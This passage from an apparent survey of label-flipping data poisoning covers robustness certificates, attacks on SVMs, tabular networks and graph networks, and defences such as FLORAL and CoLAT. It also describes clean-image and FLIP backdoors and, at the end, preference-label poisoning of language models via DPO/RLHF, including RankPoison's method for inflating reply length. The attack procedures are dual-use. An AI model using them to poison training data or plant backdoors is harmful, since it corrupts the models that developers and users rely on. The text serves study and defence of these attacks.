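All these certificates assume that the attacker can change labels but not inputs. Levine and Feizi also tested a version of partition aggregation for attackers who can add or remove whole examples. On CIFAR-10, it certified only nine such changes, with a clean accuracy of 70.16%. Relabelling an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

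The exact certificates also assume infinitely wide networks. With high probability, a real network differs from the idealised one by at most on the order of ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of its narrowest layer. Ignoring constants, that is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. The two networks could therefore give different predictions near the decision threshold. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified votes of finite networks, but used only simple linear networks and a small number of models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends label-flip certificates to much larger graphs than LabelCert could handle, and also covers attackers who change the links.

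Finally, the guarantee holds only if the number of flips stays within the radius. This is a reasonable condition for a few dishonest annotators, but not for a software labeller that gets a whole category wrong. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a program that labelled every truck as a car would produce 5,000 wrong labels, far more than the 392 that Levine and Feizi could certify for half of the test images.

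Splitting the data doesn't help, because the wrong labels end up in every part. Each of the 1,000 models would see about five trucks, all labelled "car", and nearly all the models might then vote "car" for a new truck. The certificate would be close to its maximum of 500 flips and would be valid, because changing a few hundred labels would not alter the answer. The same could happen if an antivirus engine labelled an entire malware family as harmless. Detecting such an error requires information from outside the labels, such as an audit that checks a sample of them against an independent source.

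## Experiments on flips meant to lower overall accuracy

Certificates show how many flips a prediction can withstand. To measure how much damage flips actually do, researchers flip some of the labels in a dataset, train a model on the result and count its errors. The simplest experiments use availability attacks, which are meant to cause as many errors as possible.

The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Let y be the correct training labels, y′ the altered labels and r the flip budget. The attacker looks for the y′ that

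maximises the test error of f(x; θ*),

where θ* minimises Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), y′ᵢ),

and y′ differs from y in at most r places.

The second line is ordinary training. The developer trains after the attacker has acted, so the attacker must predict the result of training for every set of flips it considers. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to check every way of flipping 20 labels out of 300, about 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a 12-core workstation had run for a month. They point out that choosing flips one at a time doesn't work well either, because each flip can change the classifier and therefore which flip would do the most harm next.

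Exact certificates solve a similar problem, but only for small datasets or special kinds of network. Other attacks use approximate methods, so the worst possible label flips could do more damage than these attacks do.

### Attacks on support vector machines

The early experiments attacked support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes to leave a wide margin on either side. The boundary is straight in the linear version and can curve with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Its position depends only on the support vectors, the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

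*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is one of the first studies of such attacks. Its method generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that causes the most test errors. According to *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), the method favours examples that the original classifier gets right with confidence, and it coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they all tilt the boundary the same way.

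Xiao, Xiao and Eckert calculated which labels to flip instead of guessing. Their algorithm, ALFA, looks for labels that fit the original classifier badly but that a new classifier could fit well. It alternates between training a classifier on the current labels and choosing the flips that fit this classifier best compared with the original one. To make choosing the flips easy, it allows labels to be partly flipped and rounds them at the end. It usually converges within ten rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

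In one test, they flipped 20 labels among 100 artificial points that a straight line could separate. The RBF classifier's error was 3.2% with correct labels, 4.0% after random flips and 32.4% after ALFA. They also tried two simple rules for choosing which labels to flip. The error was 3.5% when they flipped the labels of the 20 points nearest the boundary, as a careless annotator might do with hard cases, and 26.5% when they flipped those of the 20 furthest from it, as a malicious annotator might do with easy cases.

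The experiments measured how many labels had to be flipped on ten real datasets to raise the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With 300 training examples, the linear classifier reached that point after 37% to 48% of the labels were flipped at random, or 17% to 43% with ALFA. The RBF classifier needed 12% to 47% at random and 4% to 23% with ALFA. Although ALFA uses knowledge of how the learner works, flipping the furthest examples did at least as well against the linear classifier on half of the datasets.

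Some of these classifiers were easily damaged even by random flips. On one dataset with 100 training examples, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels reduced the RBF classifier's accuracy to chance level. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert trained every classifier with the same value of the setting that balances errors against margin width, so some of the damage may be due to poor tuning.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned each classifier separately and used 500 training examples from each of five datasets. They added two attacks. The first lets labels take values between the two classes, uses the gradient to calculate how a small change in each label would affect the loss, moves the labels in the most harmful direction and turns the largest changes into full flips. The second starts with single flips and grows them into groups that do more harm together. With 20% of the labels flipped, these attacks pushed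 the error close to 50%, while the error hardly reached 30% with random flips or the two distance rules.

The shortcuts can also miss more damaging flips. On artificial data with a straight boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels gave the linear classifier an error of 4.9% with ALFA, 5.5% with the best of ten random attempts, and 10% with the group attack.

### A faster attack on tabular data

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, attacked neural networks trained on tables of records, where often only an expert would notice a wrong label. Their algorithm, Falfa, starts with random flips and trains a network on them. It compares this network with one trained on the correct labels, then flips the labels for which the poisoned network has moved furthest towards the wrong class. With the usual loss function for classification, choosing these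 flips is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Falfa then retrains the network and repeats the process, which takes two rounds on average.

The ten datasets had between 455 and 1,600 training examples. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point, while Falfa lowered it by 7.6 points and ALFA by 7.4. ALFA was slower. On the dataset that took Falfa longest, Falfa needed 22 seconds and ALFA needed 406.

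Random flips lowered accuracy on the training labels about as fast as accuracy on the test data. Chosen flips did much less harm to training accuracy, and on the hardest dataset training accuracy rose with the number of flips. A developer who looked only at training results could conclude that the poisoned data were easy to learn from, as with the flips of applicants 6 and 7 in the loan example.

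### Deep networks and massive random error

Experiments with random labels, by contrast, seem to show that models can tolerate many errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled images per correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85% with ten randomly labelled images per correctly labelled one.

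With ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten. If a digit has one correct label and 100 random ones, about 11 of the 101 labels are correct, and each of the nine wrong answers gets about 10. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the right answer is still the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if random errors affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, which matches the limit in the theory of random classification noise.

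Deep networks can also memorise wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Zhang and others, which showed that networks can fit even random input. The dilution experiments show that a network able to memorise errors can still learn the true pattern from the same data.

### Why both findings can hold

The error counts in these experiments don't measure the same thing, because Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, whereas each flip in an attack replaces a correct label with a wrong one. They found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones.

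Random errors also tend to cancel out. When Rolnick and colleagues used 20 unreliable labels for every correct one and made one wrong answer more common than the others, accuracy hardly fell until that answer was nearly as common as the right one. An attacker can deliberately make a wrong answer that common. In the data with 100 random labels for every correct one, the right answer leads each wrong answer by about 11 labels to 10. Changing the one reliable label in each 101 to a particular wrong answer would put that answer ahead by 11 to 10. A network may therefore tolerate a huge amount of random error and still be vulnerable to an attacker who changes another 1% of the labels.

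Flipping the points nearest the boundary did little harm in the 2012 experiment, and the loan example suggests why. Applicants 5 and 6 are the closest to the true cut-off, but they lie on opposite sides of it. If the attacker flips both, the learner moves the cut-off by only one place, to 5 or 7. Flipping 7 and 8 moves it by three places, because both flips push it the same way. Chosen flips do the most harm when a single wrong boundary can fit most of them.

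The effect of flipped labels also depends on dataset size. The attacks on support vector machines and tabular data used between 100 and 1,600 training examples. In the digit experiments, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. More data also made the RBF classifier harder to attack. On one dataset, the share of labels ALFA needed to flip rose from 1.4% to 3.9% as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples. For the linear classifier the share stayed roughly the same, so a larger dataset does not protect every model against an attacker who can flip a fixed share of its labels.

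The harm can also depend on how long the model is trained. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained the language model RoBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy peaked at 86.8% and then fell to 83.6% by the end of training. With correct labels, it barely fell. One possible explanation is that the network learned the general pattern first and the wrong labels later. Stopping early would help, but a developer needs correctly labelled test data to know when to stop. Rolnick and colleagues had a similar advantage, because they chose the learning rate that worked best at each level of error.

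### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that random errors can harm simple models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) compared three classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using 8,000 training images from each dataset. They describe the flips as an attack but chose them at random.

| Classifier | Dataset | Points lost at 5% flips | At 10% | At 20% |
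|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Digits | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Logistic regression | Clothing | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | Digits | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | Clothing | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Random forest | Digits | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | Clothing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees, which probably averages out much of the error. The smallest differences in the table mean little, since 0.2 points is only four of the 2,000 test images. The drops in accuracy of the two linear models don't contradict the theory, which guarantees good results under random errors only with enough data. The comparison includes no deliberately chosen flips, so it cannot show whether a random forest would withstand a real attacker.

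Chosen flips still greatly reduce the accuracy of graph neural networks. These models classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, by combining information from each item and its neighbours. Usually only a few items have labels, and a wrong label can affect predictions for many others. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) tested two existing attacks, NTK and SMulti, in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*. On Cora ML, a graph with about 280 training labels, an undefended network was 82.7% accurate with correct labels. With 10% of them flipped, accuracy fell to 64.7% under NTK and 66.7% under SMulti. With 30% flipped, it fell to 46.3% and 35.6%.

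A graph with about 169,000 nodes lost less accuracy when the attacker flipped 10% of the training labels, falling from 70.9% to 68.4% under NTK and 64.4% under SMulti. But neither attack could handle the whole graph, so Bissessur and colleagues cut it into pieces and attacked each one separately. The smaller loss could be due to the larger dataset or to the weaker, piecewise attack. At 30%, accuracy on the large graph also fell sharply, to 47.4% under NTK and 20.7% under SMulti.

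The film review experiment also leaves open how much damage the best possible attack on a large dataset would do. Bal and colleagues started with 50,000 reviews, including those they kept for testing, and flipping 10% of the training labels lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.8 points. But they chose the flips by estimating which individual reviews had the most influence, and didn't search for the combination that would do the most harm.

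| Experiment | Training labels | Labels flipped | Points lost, random flips | Points lost, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, artificial data, RBF classifier | 100 | 20% | 0.8 | 29.2 |
| Chang and colleagues, average of ten tables | 455 to 1,600 | 10% | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Bal and colleagues, film reviews, RoBERTa | Tens of thousands | 10% | Not reported | 0.8 |
| Bissessur and colleagues, Cora ML | About 280 | 10% | Not reported | 16.0 to 18.0 |

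### Training against flips

One defence against label flips is adversarial training, which usually means training a model on inputs that someone has altered to cause errors. Bal and colleagues apply this to labels in a method called FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the examples with the most influence on the decision boundary and flips the labels of a random half of them. The model then takes one training step on the altered labels.

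FLORAL's label flips can correct labels that were already wrong, because with only two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it right. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels this way. The changing labels also stop the model from relying too heavily on any one example.

On 2,000 artificial points with a curved boundary, FLORAL finished with 76.8% accuracy when the attacker had flipped 25% of the labels, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine and 64.7% for a neural network. With correct labels, FLORAL did about as well as the ordinary support vector machine.

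Nearly all of the improvement on film reviews, which looks more impressive, came from replacing the final classifier rather than from FLORAL itself. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa finished at 77.2% accuracy. An ordinary support vector machine on features extracted from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, and FLORAL, also on RoBERTa features, reached 86.4%. Bal and colleagues had also used RoBERTa to choose the flips, so the attack may have suited RoBERTa better than a support vector machine.

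For graphs, Bissessur and colleagues developed a related method, CoLAT. A second network flags items whose labels don't match those of their neighbours. CoLAT gives the most suspicious items the labels that fit the classifier's predictions least, trains the classifier on them and repeats the process. On Cora ML with 30% of the labels flipped by SMulti, CoLAT raised accuracy from 35.6% to 67.4%.

In one run with 28 poisoned labels, CoLAT restored 10 but corrupted 13 correct ones. That left 31 wrong labels, three more than before, yet accuracy rose by 12%. The improvement can't simply have come from cleaner data. The second network helped much less when Bissessur and colleagues used it only once, to correct suspicious labels before training.

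CoLAT works best when linked items usually belong to the same class. On a graph where they often belong to different classes, it did slightly worse than ordinary training under NTK at flip rates of 5% to 20%. On the large graph with 10% of the labels flipped, it lost 0.3 points under NTK and gained 1.3 under SMulti. The main tests of FLORAL and CoLAT used attacks that were not designed to defeat them, and an attacker who knew about either defence might choose different flips. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may work less well against other attacks.

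### How realistic the attacker is

Most of these attackers know far more than an annotator would. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who has the full training set and complete knowledge of the learner, and leave attackers with less knowledge to future work. Falfa needs the training data and the design of the network. Bal and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the model could use a support vector machine as a substitute, but even that requires many more examples than one annotator normally sees. Mislabelling the easiest cases needs much less information and did well against linear classifiers.

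A budget of 10% is less realistic for larger datasets. If ten thousand contractors shared a labelling job equally, flipping 10% of the labels would take a thousand of them. On Cora ML, 10% is only 28 labels, which one annotator could easily change. Results from the small datasets in these experiments may not generalize well to models trained on millions of labels, but the experiments are a fair test for fields where labels are scarce and a few experts supply them all.

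An accuracy check on correctly labelled test data would reveal most of this damage. A developer who saw an existing model lose seven points of accuracy after retraining would probably look for a cause. With a new dataset, the developer would have no earlier result for comparison and might conclude that the task was hard. An attacker who wants the poisoned model to stay in use has good reason to choose flips that leave its overall accuracy intact.

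## Experiments on flips aimed at one outcome

Attackers who want one particular error can often cause it by flipping a few labels, while the model keeps working on other inputs. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, relabelling two images was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify one handwritten 0. Most attackers would want more than one wrong prediction, and might want the model to fail on a whole class or on every input that contains a trigger.

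### Relabelling one class

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small convolutional network to recognise vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. With correct labels, the network was 87.6% accurate and almost never mistook a truck for a car. Dahme then picked 48 training clips of trucks at random (0.5% of the dataset) and changed their labels to "car". Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy remained 87.6%.

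Overall accuracy can hide such a failure because small classes contribute little to it. If class c makes up a share β_c of the test data, and the model gets a share a_c of that class right, then

accuracy = Σ β_c a_c.

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy on one class from a to a′ and leaves accuracy on the other classes unchanged. If that class makes up a share β of the data, overall accuracy falls by β(a − a′), which cannot exceed β.

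Misclassifying every example of a class that holds 3% of the data lowers overall accuracy by at most three percentage points. If 30 of 1,000 test clips are trucks, a model that recognised all 30 before the attack and none afterwards would make 30 more errors. If it had recognised only 24 before the attack, its accuracy could fall by at most 2.4 points.

Dahme writes that the bound holds for any attack method, but it holds only if the damage stays within one class. Labelling trucks as cars might also lead a model to mistake buses for cars, and the total loss could then be larger. The damage seemed to stay within the class in one experiment on CIFAR-10, which Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) ran as a baseline for their own attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They relabelled all 5,000 training images of trucks, and accuracy fell by 9.4 points, from 92.4% to 83.0%. The bound is ten points,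 since each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10.

### How far the truck result generalises

The figure of 0.5% understates how much Dahme's attack changed the truck class. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips mislabelled 26% of them. Flipping a similar share had much less effect on CIFAR-10. When Jha and colleagues relabelled 30% of the trucks at random, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to only 23% of the test trucks, which also carried a faint pattern.

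The imbalance between classes probably explains much of the difference. Cars outnumbered trucks by about 31 to 1 in the recordings, so a network will usually be most accurate if it classifies ambiguous vehicles as cars. A model that always predicted "car" would be 84.4% accurate, only 3.2 points below Dahme's network, and would misclassify every truck as a car, as the attacker wanted.

Accuracy also did not change at all, which is odd. If the original network had recognised every truck, misclassifying 95.7% of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the network improved on other classes by chance, or it had already been getting most trucks wrong, perhaps by calling them buses. In the second case, the attack mainly replaced one wrong answer with another. The original accuracy on trucks would show which explanation is right, but Dahme does not report it.

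The sample is also small. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 39 trucks, in which each truck accounts for 2.6 percentage points. Dahme also lists a run with 192 flipped trucks, which is more than the training set contained. The experiment used one small network and one dataset, so it is weak evidence for how many flips a larger system could withstand. The bound applies much more generally because it follows from the definition of accuracy.

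A developer who measures accuracy separately for each class can detect this attack, as Dahme points out, if the test labels are correct. An attacker could avoid that check by targeting a group smaller than a class, such as trucks recorded at night. If the group made up 3% of the trucks, misclassifying all of it would lower accuracy on trucks by only three percentage points.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes attacks of this kind on images, text and tables. The attacker adds mislabelled examples from the chosen group instead of relabelling existing ones. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), adding mislabelled examples reduced a support vector machine's accuracy on one group to 2.8%. The method was less effective on larger groups and much less effective on the whole population. Examples in a small group tend to resemble one another, so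 a few wrong labels can affect all of them.

One-class flips can also corrupt models that generate images. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) analyses generators that draw a requested class and that several participants train together without pooling their data. Suppose a small share β of the examples labelled "2" are really 3s. The difference between the generator's 2s and real 3s then shrinks in proportion to β. The distance between the generator's 2s and real 2s, which a defender would more naturally measure, grows only in proportion to β². If β is 10%, the two effects are on the order of 0.1 and 0.01, so the harm can become substantial while the distance from real 2s is still small.

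### Using objects in the images as a trigger

Dahme also tried to install a backdoor by stamping a bright square on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the 48 relabelled trucks. A useful backdoor would make the network misclassify trucks with the square but still recognise those without it. Instead, the network classified 94.9% of trucks as cars with or without the square, because it had already stopped recognising trucks.

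An attacker who controls only the labels cannot add a trigger to the training images, as the BadNets researchers did, but can use something already in the images as the trigger. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) did this with multi-label models, which list all the objects they recognise in a picture. Their trigger was a combination of objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light.

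The attacker finds the training images that contain people, cars and traffic lights, and removes "traffic light" from their labels. A model trained on the altered data learns to overlook traffic lights when people and cars are also present. Other changes to the labels can make the model report a truck that isn't there, or mistake a car for a truck.

Chen and colleagues tested the traffic-light attack on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, by altering the labels of about 1.5% of the training images. They trained two types of model and tested them on images that contained the trigger and that clean models had labelled correctly. The backdoored models missed the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of these images. Their mean average precision, a standard score for multi-label models, fell by only 0.5 and 0.3 points.

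Attackers who cannot add images have to choose as their trigger a combination of objects that already occurs often enough in the dataset. Short combinations worked better than long ones. Images that contain only some of the trigger's objects keep their correct labels and counteract the attack, and a longer combination leaves more of these images.

Any busy junction may activate this trigger, so ordinary test images can reveal the backdoor. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, repeated the attack on two smaller datasets. Mean average precision fell by about two points overall but by around 20 points for the class under attack, so a class-by-class check would probably have exposed the attack.

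*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to ordinary classifiers, which give each image a single label. The attacker relabels selected training images and later makes small changes to a test image to activate the backdoor. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack worked less than half the time on CIFAR-10.

### FLIP and triggers that never appear in training

Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker can install a backdoor by changing only the training labels, even though the trigger appears in none of the victim's training images. They call the attack FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison). Their main trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, and the attacker wants the model to classify any truck with this pattern as a deer.

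An example's label affects how that example changes the model during training, as in logistic regression. FLIP uses this by searching for labels that make ordinary images change the model the way images with the trigger would.

The attacker first trains a model on conventionally backdoored data, which includes trucks that carry the pattern and are labelled "deer", and saves copies of the model during training. The attacker uses this model only as a guide and never gives it to the victim.

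Next, the attacker takes one of the saved copies, with parameters θ, and trains it for one step in two different ways. A step on the backdoored images gives parameters θ_b. A step on the untouched versions of the same images, with adjustable labels, gives θ_u. The attacker changes the labels to minimise

‖θ_b − θ_u‖² / ‖θ_b − θ‖².

The numerator measures how far apart the two steps end up. The denominator stops the large steps early in training from dominating. The attacker repeats this with many saved copies to find labels that should lead a new model along nearly the same path as the backdoored one. Matching one step at a time avoids retraining a model for every possible set of flips.

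At this stage, each label is a set of probabilities, such as 60% truck and 40% deer. To turn these into ordinary labels, the attacker ranks the images by how strongly their new labels favour a wrong class over the correct one, then flips the labels of those ranked highest.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The last column is for flips of randomly chosen trucks.

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, FLIP | Attack success, random trucks |
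|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | Not applicable |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% | Not reported |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% | Not reported |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 23.0% |

With 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels, the backdoor worked almost every time and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The same number of random truck flips lowered clean accuracy by nearly as much, to 90.0%. Each FLIP flip is therefore no less harmful to clean accuracy than a random one, but the attacker needs far fewer of them to plant the backdoor. Jha and colleagues also tried flipping the images that most resembled the wave pattern, but 1,500 of these flips gave a success rate of only 32.0%, so the best images to flip are evidently not just those that look like the trigger.

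The results varied with the trigger, the model and the dataset. A trigger that changed three pixels had a success rate of 29.9% after 1,500 flips. With the wave pattern and the same number of flips, the success rate was 82.4% on ResNet-18, a larger network, 69.5% on VGG-19, another common design, and 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes. When the attacker wanted the model to classify images from any other class, not only trucks, as deer, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 95.6%.

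The loss of 2.5 points might go unnoticed in overall accuracy but could be obvious in accuracy on trucks. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks, about 26% of that class. If the whole loss came from trucks, the model would misclassify an extra 25% of them even without the trigger. Audits that look for suspicious labels can also remove some or all of the backdoor.

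### Soft labels from a teacher model

A teacher model can give its student soft labels, which assign a probability to every class. Developers had regarded training on these labels as a defence against backdoors, because the student learns only from clean images. Jha and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary backdoor does not spread this way. Their backdoored teacher misclassified 99.9% of the images with the trigger, but its student misclassified only 0.2%. The teacher's bad behaviour appears only when the trigger is present, and its labels for clean images contain little trace of it.

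The variant softFLIP avoids this by corrupting the labels of the clean images. It omits FLIP's last step and keeps the labels as probabilities, which the attacker can mix with the correct labels to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, giving the correct labels 80% of the weight produced an attack success rate of 86.1% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Rounding the same mixed labels to single classes reduced the success rate to 57.3%, so much of the attack's strength came from the probabilities.

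In this experiment, the attacker sets the soft label of each training image directly. A real attacker would need a teacher that produces those labels, or control of the service that delivers them. Publishing a conventionally backdoored teacher would not achieve the same result.

### An independent reproduction

Dey and Islam repeated the main FLIP experiment, using the labels that Jha and colleagues released for the wave pattern. With 1,500 flips, the attack's average success rate over three training runs was 99.73%, compared with the published 99.8%. Clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for their model trained on correct labels.

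They also used FLIP to generate new labels for three other pairs of classes. The success rate was 99.4% for getting cars classified as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats and 94.4% for cats as dogs. Some of the errors on dogs would have happened anyway, since a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. These results suggest that FLIP works beyond the original set of labels.

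A small black-and-white patch was much less successful as a trigger. Jha and colleagues had reported a success rate of 99.9% with 1,500 flips, but Dey and Islam got 32.4% in a single run. Clean accuracy was almost identical in the two experiments, which suggests that a training problem did not cause the lower success rate.

However, Jha and colleagues put a patch in all four corners so that it would survive the random cropping of images during training, while Dey and Islam put it in only one corner. Dey and Islam consider the comparison unfair and draw no conclusion about defences from it. The low figure is therefore not good evidence against the original result, but the result for the patch still lacks independent confirmation. Confirmation matters because the patch was the most efficient trigger in the original paper, which reported a 95.3% success rate after only 300 flips.

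### Whether a single annotator could do it

Mislabelling a class requires no technical knowledge. An annotator only has to label every truck as "car", but must be given enough trucks to label. If Dahme's clips had been assigned to annotators at random, one person would have needed to label about a quarter of the dataset to flip 48 trucks. That is realistic in a project with three or four annotators who do not check each other's work, but not in one with hundreds.

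FLIP requires much more preparation. The attacker needs a large share of the training images before submitting the labels, and must be able to add the trigger to images once the model is in use. Preparing the labels takes little computation, however. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could do it in just under an hour on one graphics processor.

Knowing the victim's model helps, but Jha and colleagues found that it was not essential. Labels designed for ResNet-32 succeeded 98.0% of the time on ResNet-18 and 63.0% on VGG-19. The success rate fell to 40.2% on a large pretrained model when only its final layer was retrained. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, describe FLIP as highly sensitive to the victim model's design. They tested it on more datasets and tried to redirect images from all the other classes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

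FLIP's success depends more on how many of the training images the attacker knows. With 1,500 flips, its success rate was 98.5% when the attacker knew 80% of the images, 74.1% at 40% and 21.8% at 20%. At 20%, the attacker sees 10,000 images and mislabels 15% of them, which even a small check of the attacker's labels would probably reveal.

Xu and colleagues designed an attack that needs less access. They train a generator to find a trigger rather than choosing one in advance. The trigger is a natural variation, such as the background colour, that is easy for a model to detect but has little to do with the class. The attacker relabels the training images that show this variation most clearly, and later activates the backdoor by using the generator to add the same variation to a new image.

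With access to only 10% of CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 90.3% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 points. FLIP succeeded 20.4% of the time with the same access. When the attacker could see the whole dataset, relabelling 45 images, or 0.1% of those outside the target class, gave a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, relabelling the same share worked only 45.9% of the time.

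One person could plausibly label 10% of a dataset like CIFAR-10. That is 5,000 images, or about seven hours of work at five seconds each. But the person would also have to train the generator before submitting the labels, and later run each target image through it. That last step is easier with uploaded pictures than with a real truck in front of a camera. In the experiments, the generator also received the correct class of every image it altered.

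If ten thousand contractors shared the same job equally, each would label only five images, too few to plant any of these backdoors. A labelling company could plant one much more easily. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who sees the whole dataset and can choose which labels to change without knowing anything about the model.

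## Experiments on corrupted preference labels for language models

The image and sound experiments changed labels that name a class, such as "truck" or "deer". Chatbot developers also train on preference labels, in which an annotator, a user or a program marks the better of two replies to a prompt. A truck labelled "deer" is plainly wrong, but honest annotators often disagree about which reply is better, so a false preference label can look like ordinary disagreement.

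### How preference labels train a language model

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into the chance of winning a comparison. If replies A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%.

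In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to produce these scores. Training minimises the sum of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all labelled pairs. The language model then writes replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Language models tend to collapse into nonsense if they pursue the score alone, so the developer maximises

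average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the language model and π_ref is a copy of it from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' replies differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, summarise the derivation. The model that maximises the expression above gives each reply y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

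r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + c(x).

The term c(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a winning reply w and a losing reply l:

−log σ(β log(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x))).

DPO trains the language model directly on preference labels, whereas in RLHF the labels affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. An attack on RLHF can therefore corrupt the reward model and still leave the language model almost unchanged.

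### What one swapped label does

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Reply A gives Canberra, reply B gives Sydney, and the reward model already scores A 2.2 points higher, which implies a probability of about 0.9 that A is preferred. If the label marks A as better, the loss widens the gap with a gradient of size 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If someone swaps the label, the loss narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.9. The swap reverses the update and makes it nine times as large, as flipping the label did for the spam message.

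The two forces add up to 1 whatever the current scores are, so the effect of a swap is unusually easy to predict. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved a version of this for DPO with log-linear policies, which are simplified language models that rate each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. Swapping a label changes the gradient, which determines the training step, by β times the difference between the two replies' features. That change stays the same throughout training, so an attacker can add up the effects of many swaps in advance, whereas attacks such as Falfa require retraining the model to measure the effects of their flips.

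### Attacks that only swap labels

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a malicious annotator who can swap labels but cannot change the prompts or replies. The annotator wants the model to write longer replies, which cost more because AI companies commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word).

The RankPoison method first selects pairs in which the preferred reply is the shorter one. It discards pairs whose replies differ greatly in reward, because swapping their labels would do the most damage to the model's safety training. Of the remaining pairs, it swaps the labels of those with the largest difference in length.

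Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 330,000 pairs of replies labelled for harmlessness. They swapped 5% of the labels and, for comparison, swapped the same number at random among pairs whose preferred reply was shorter.

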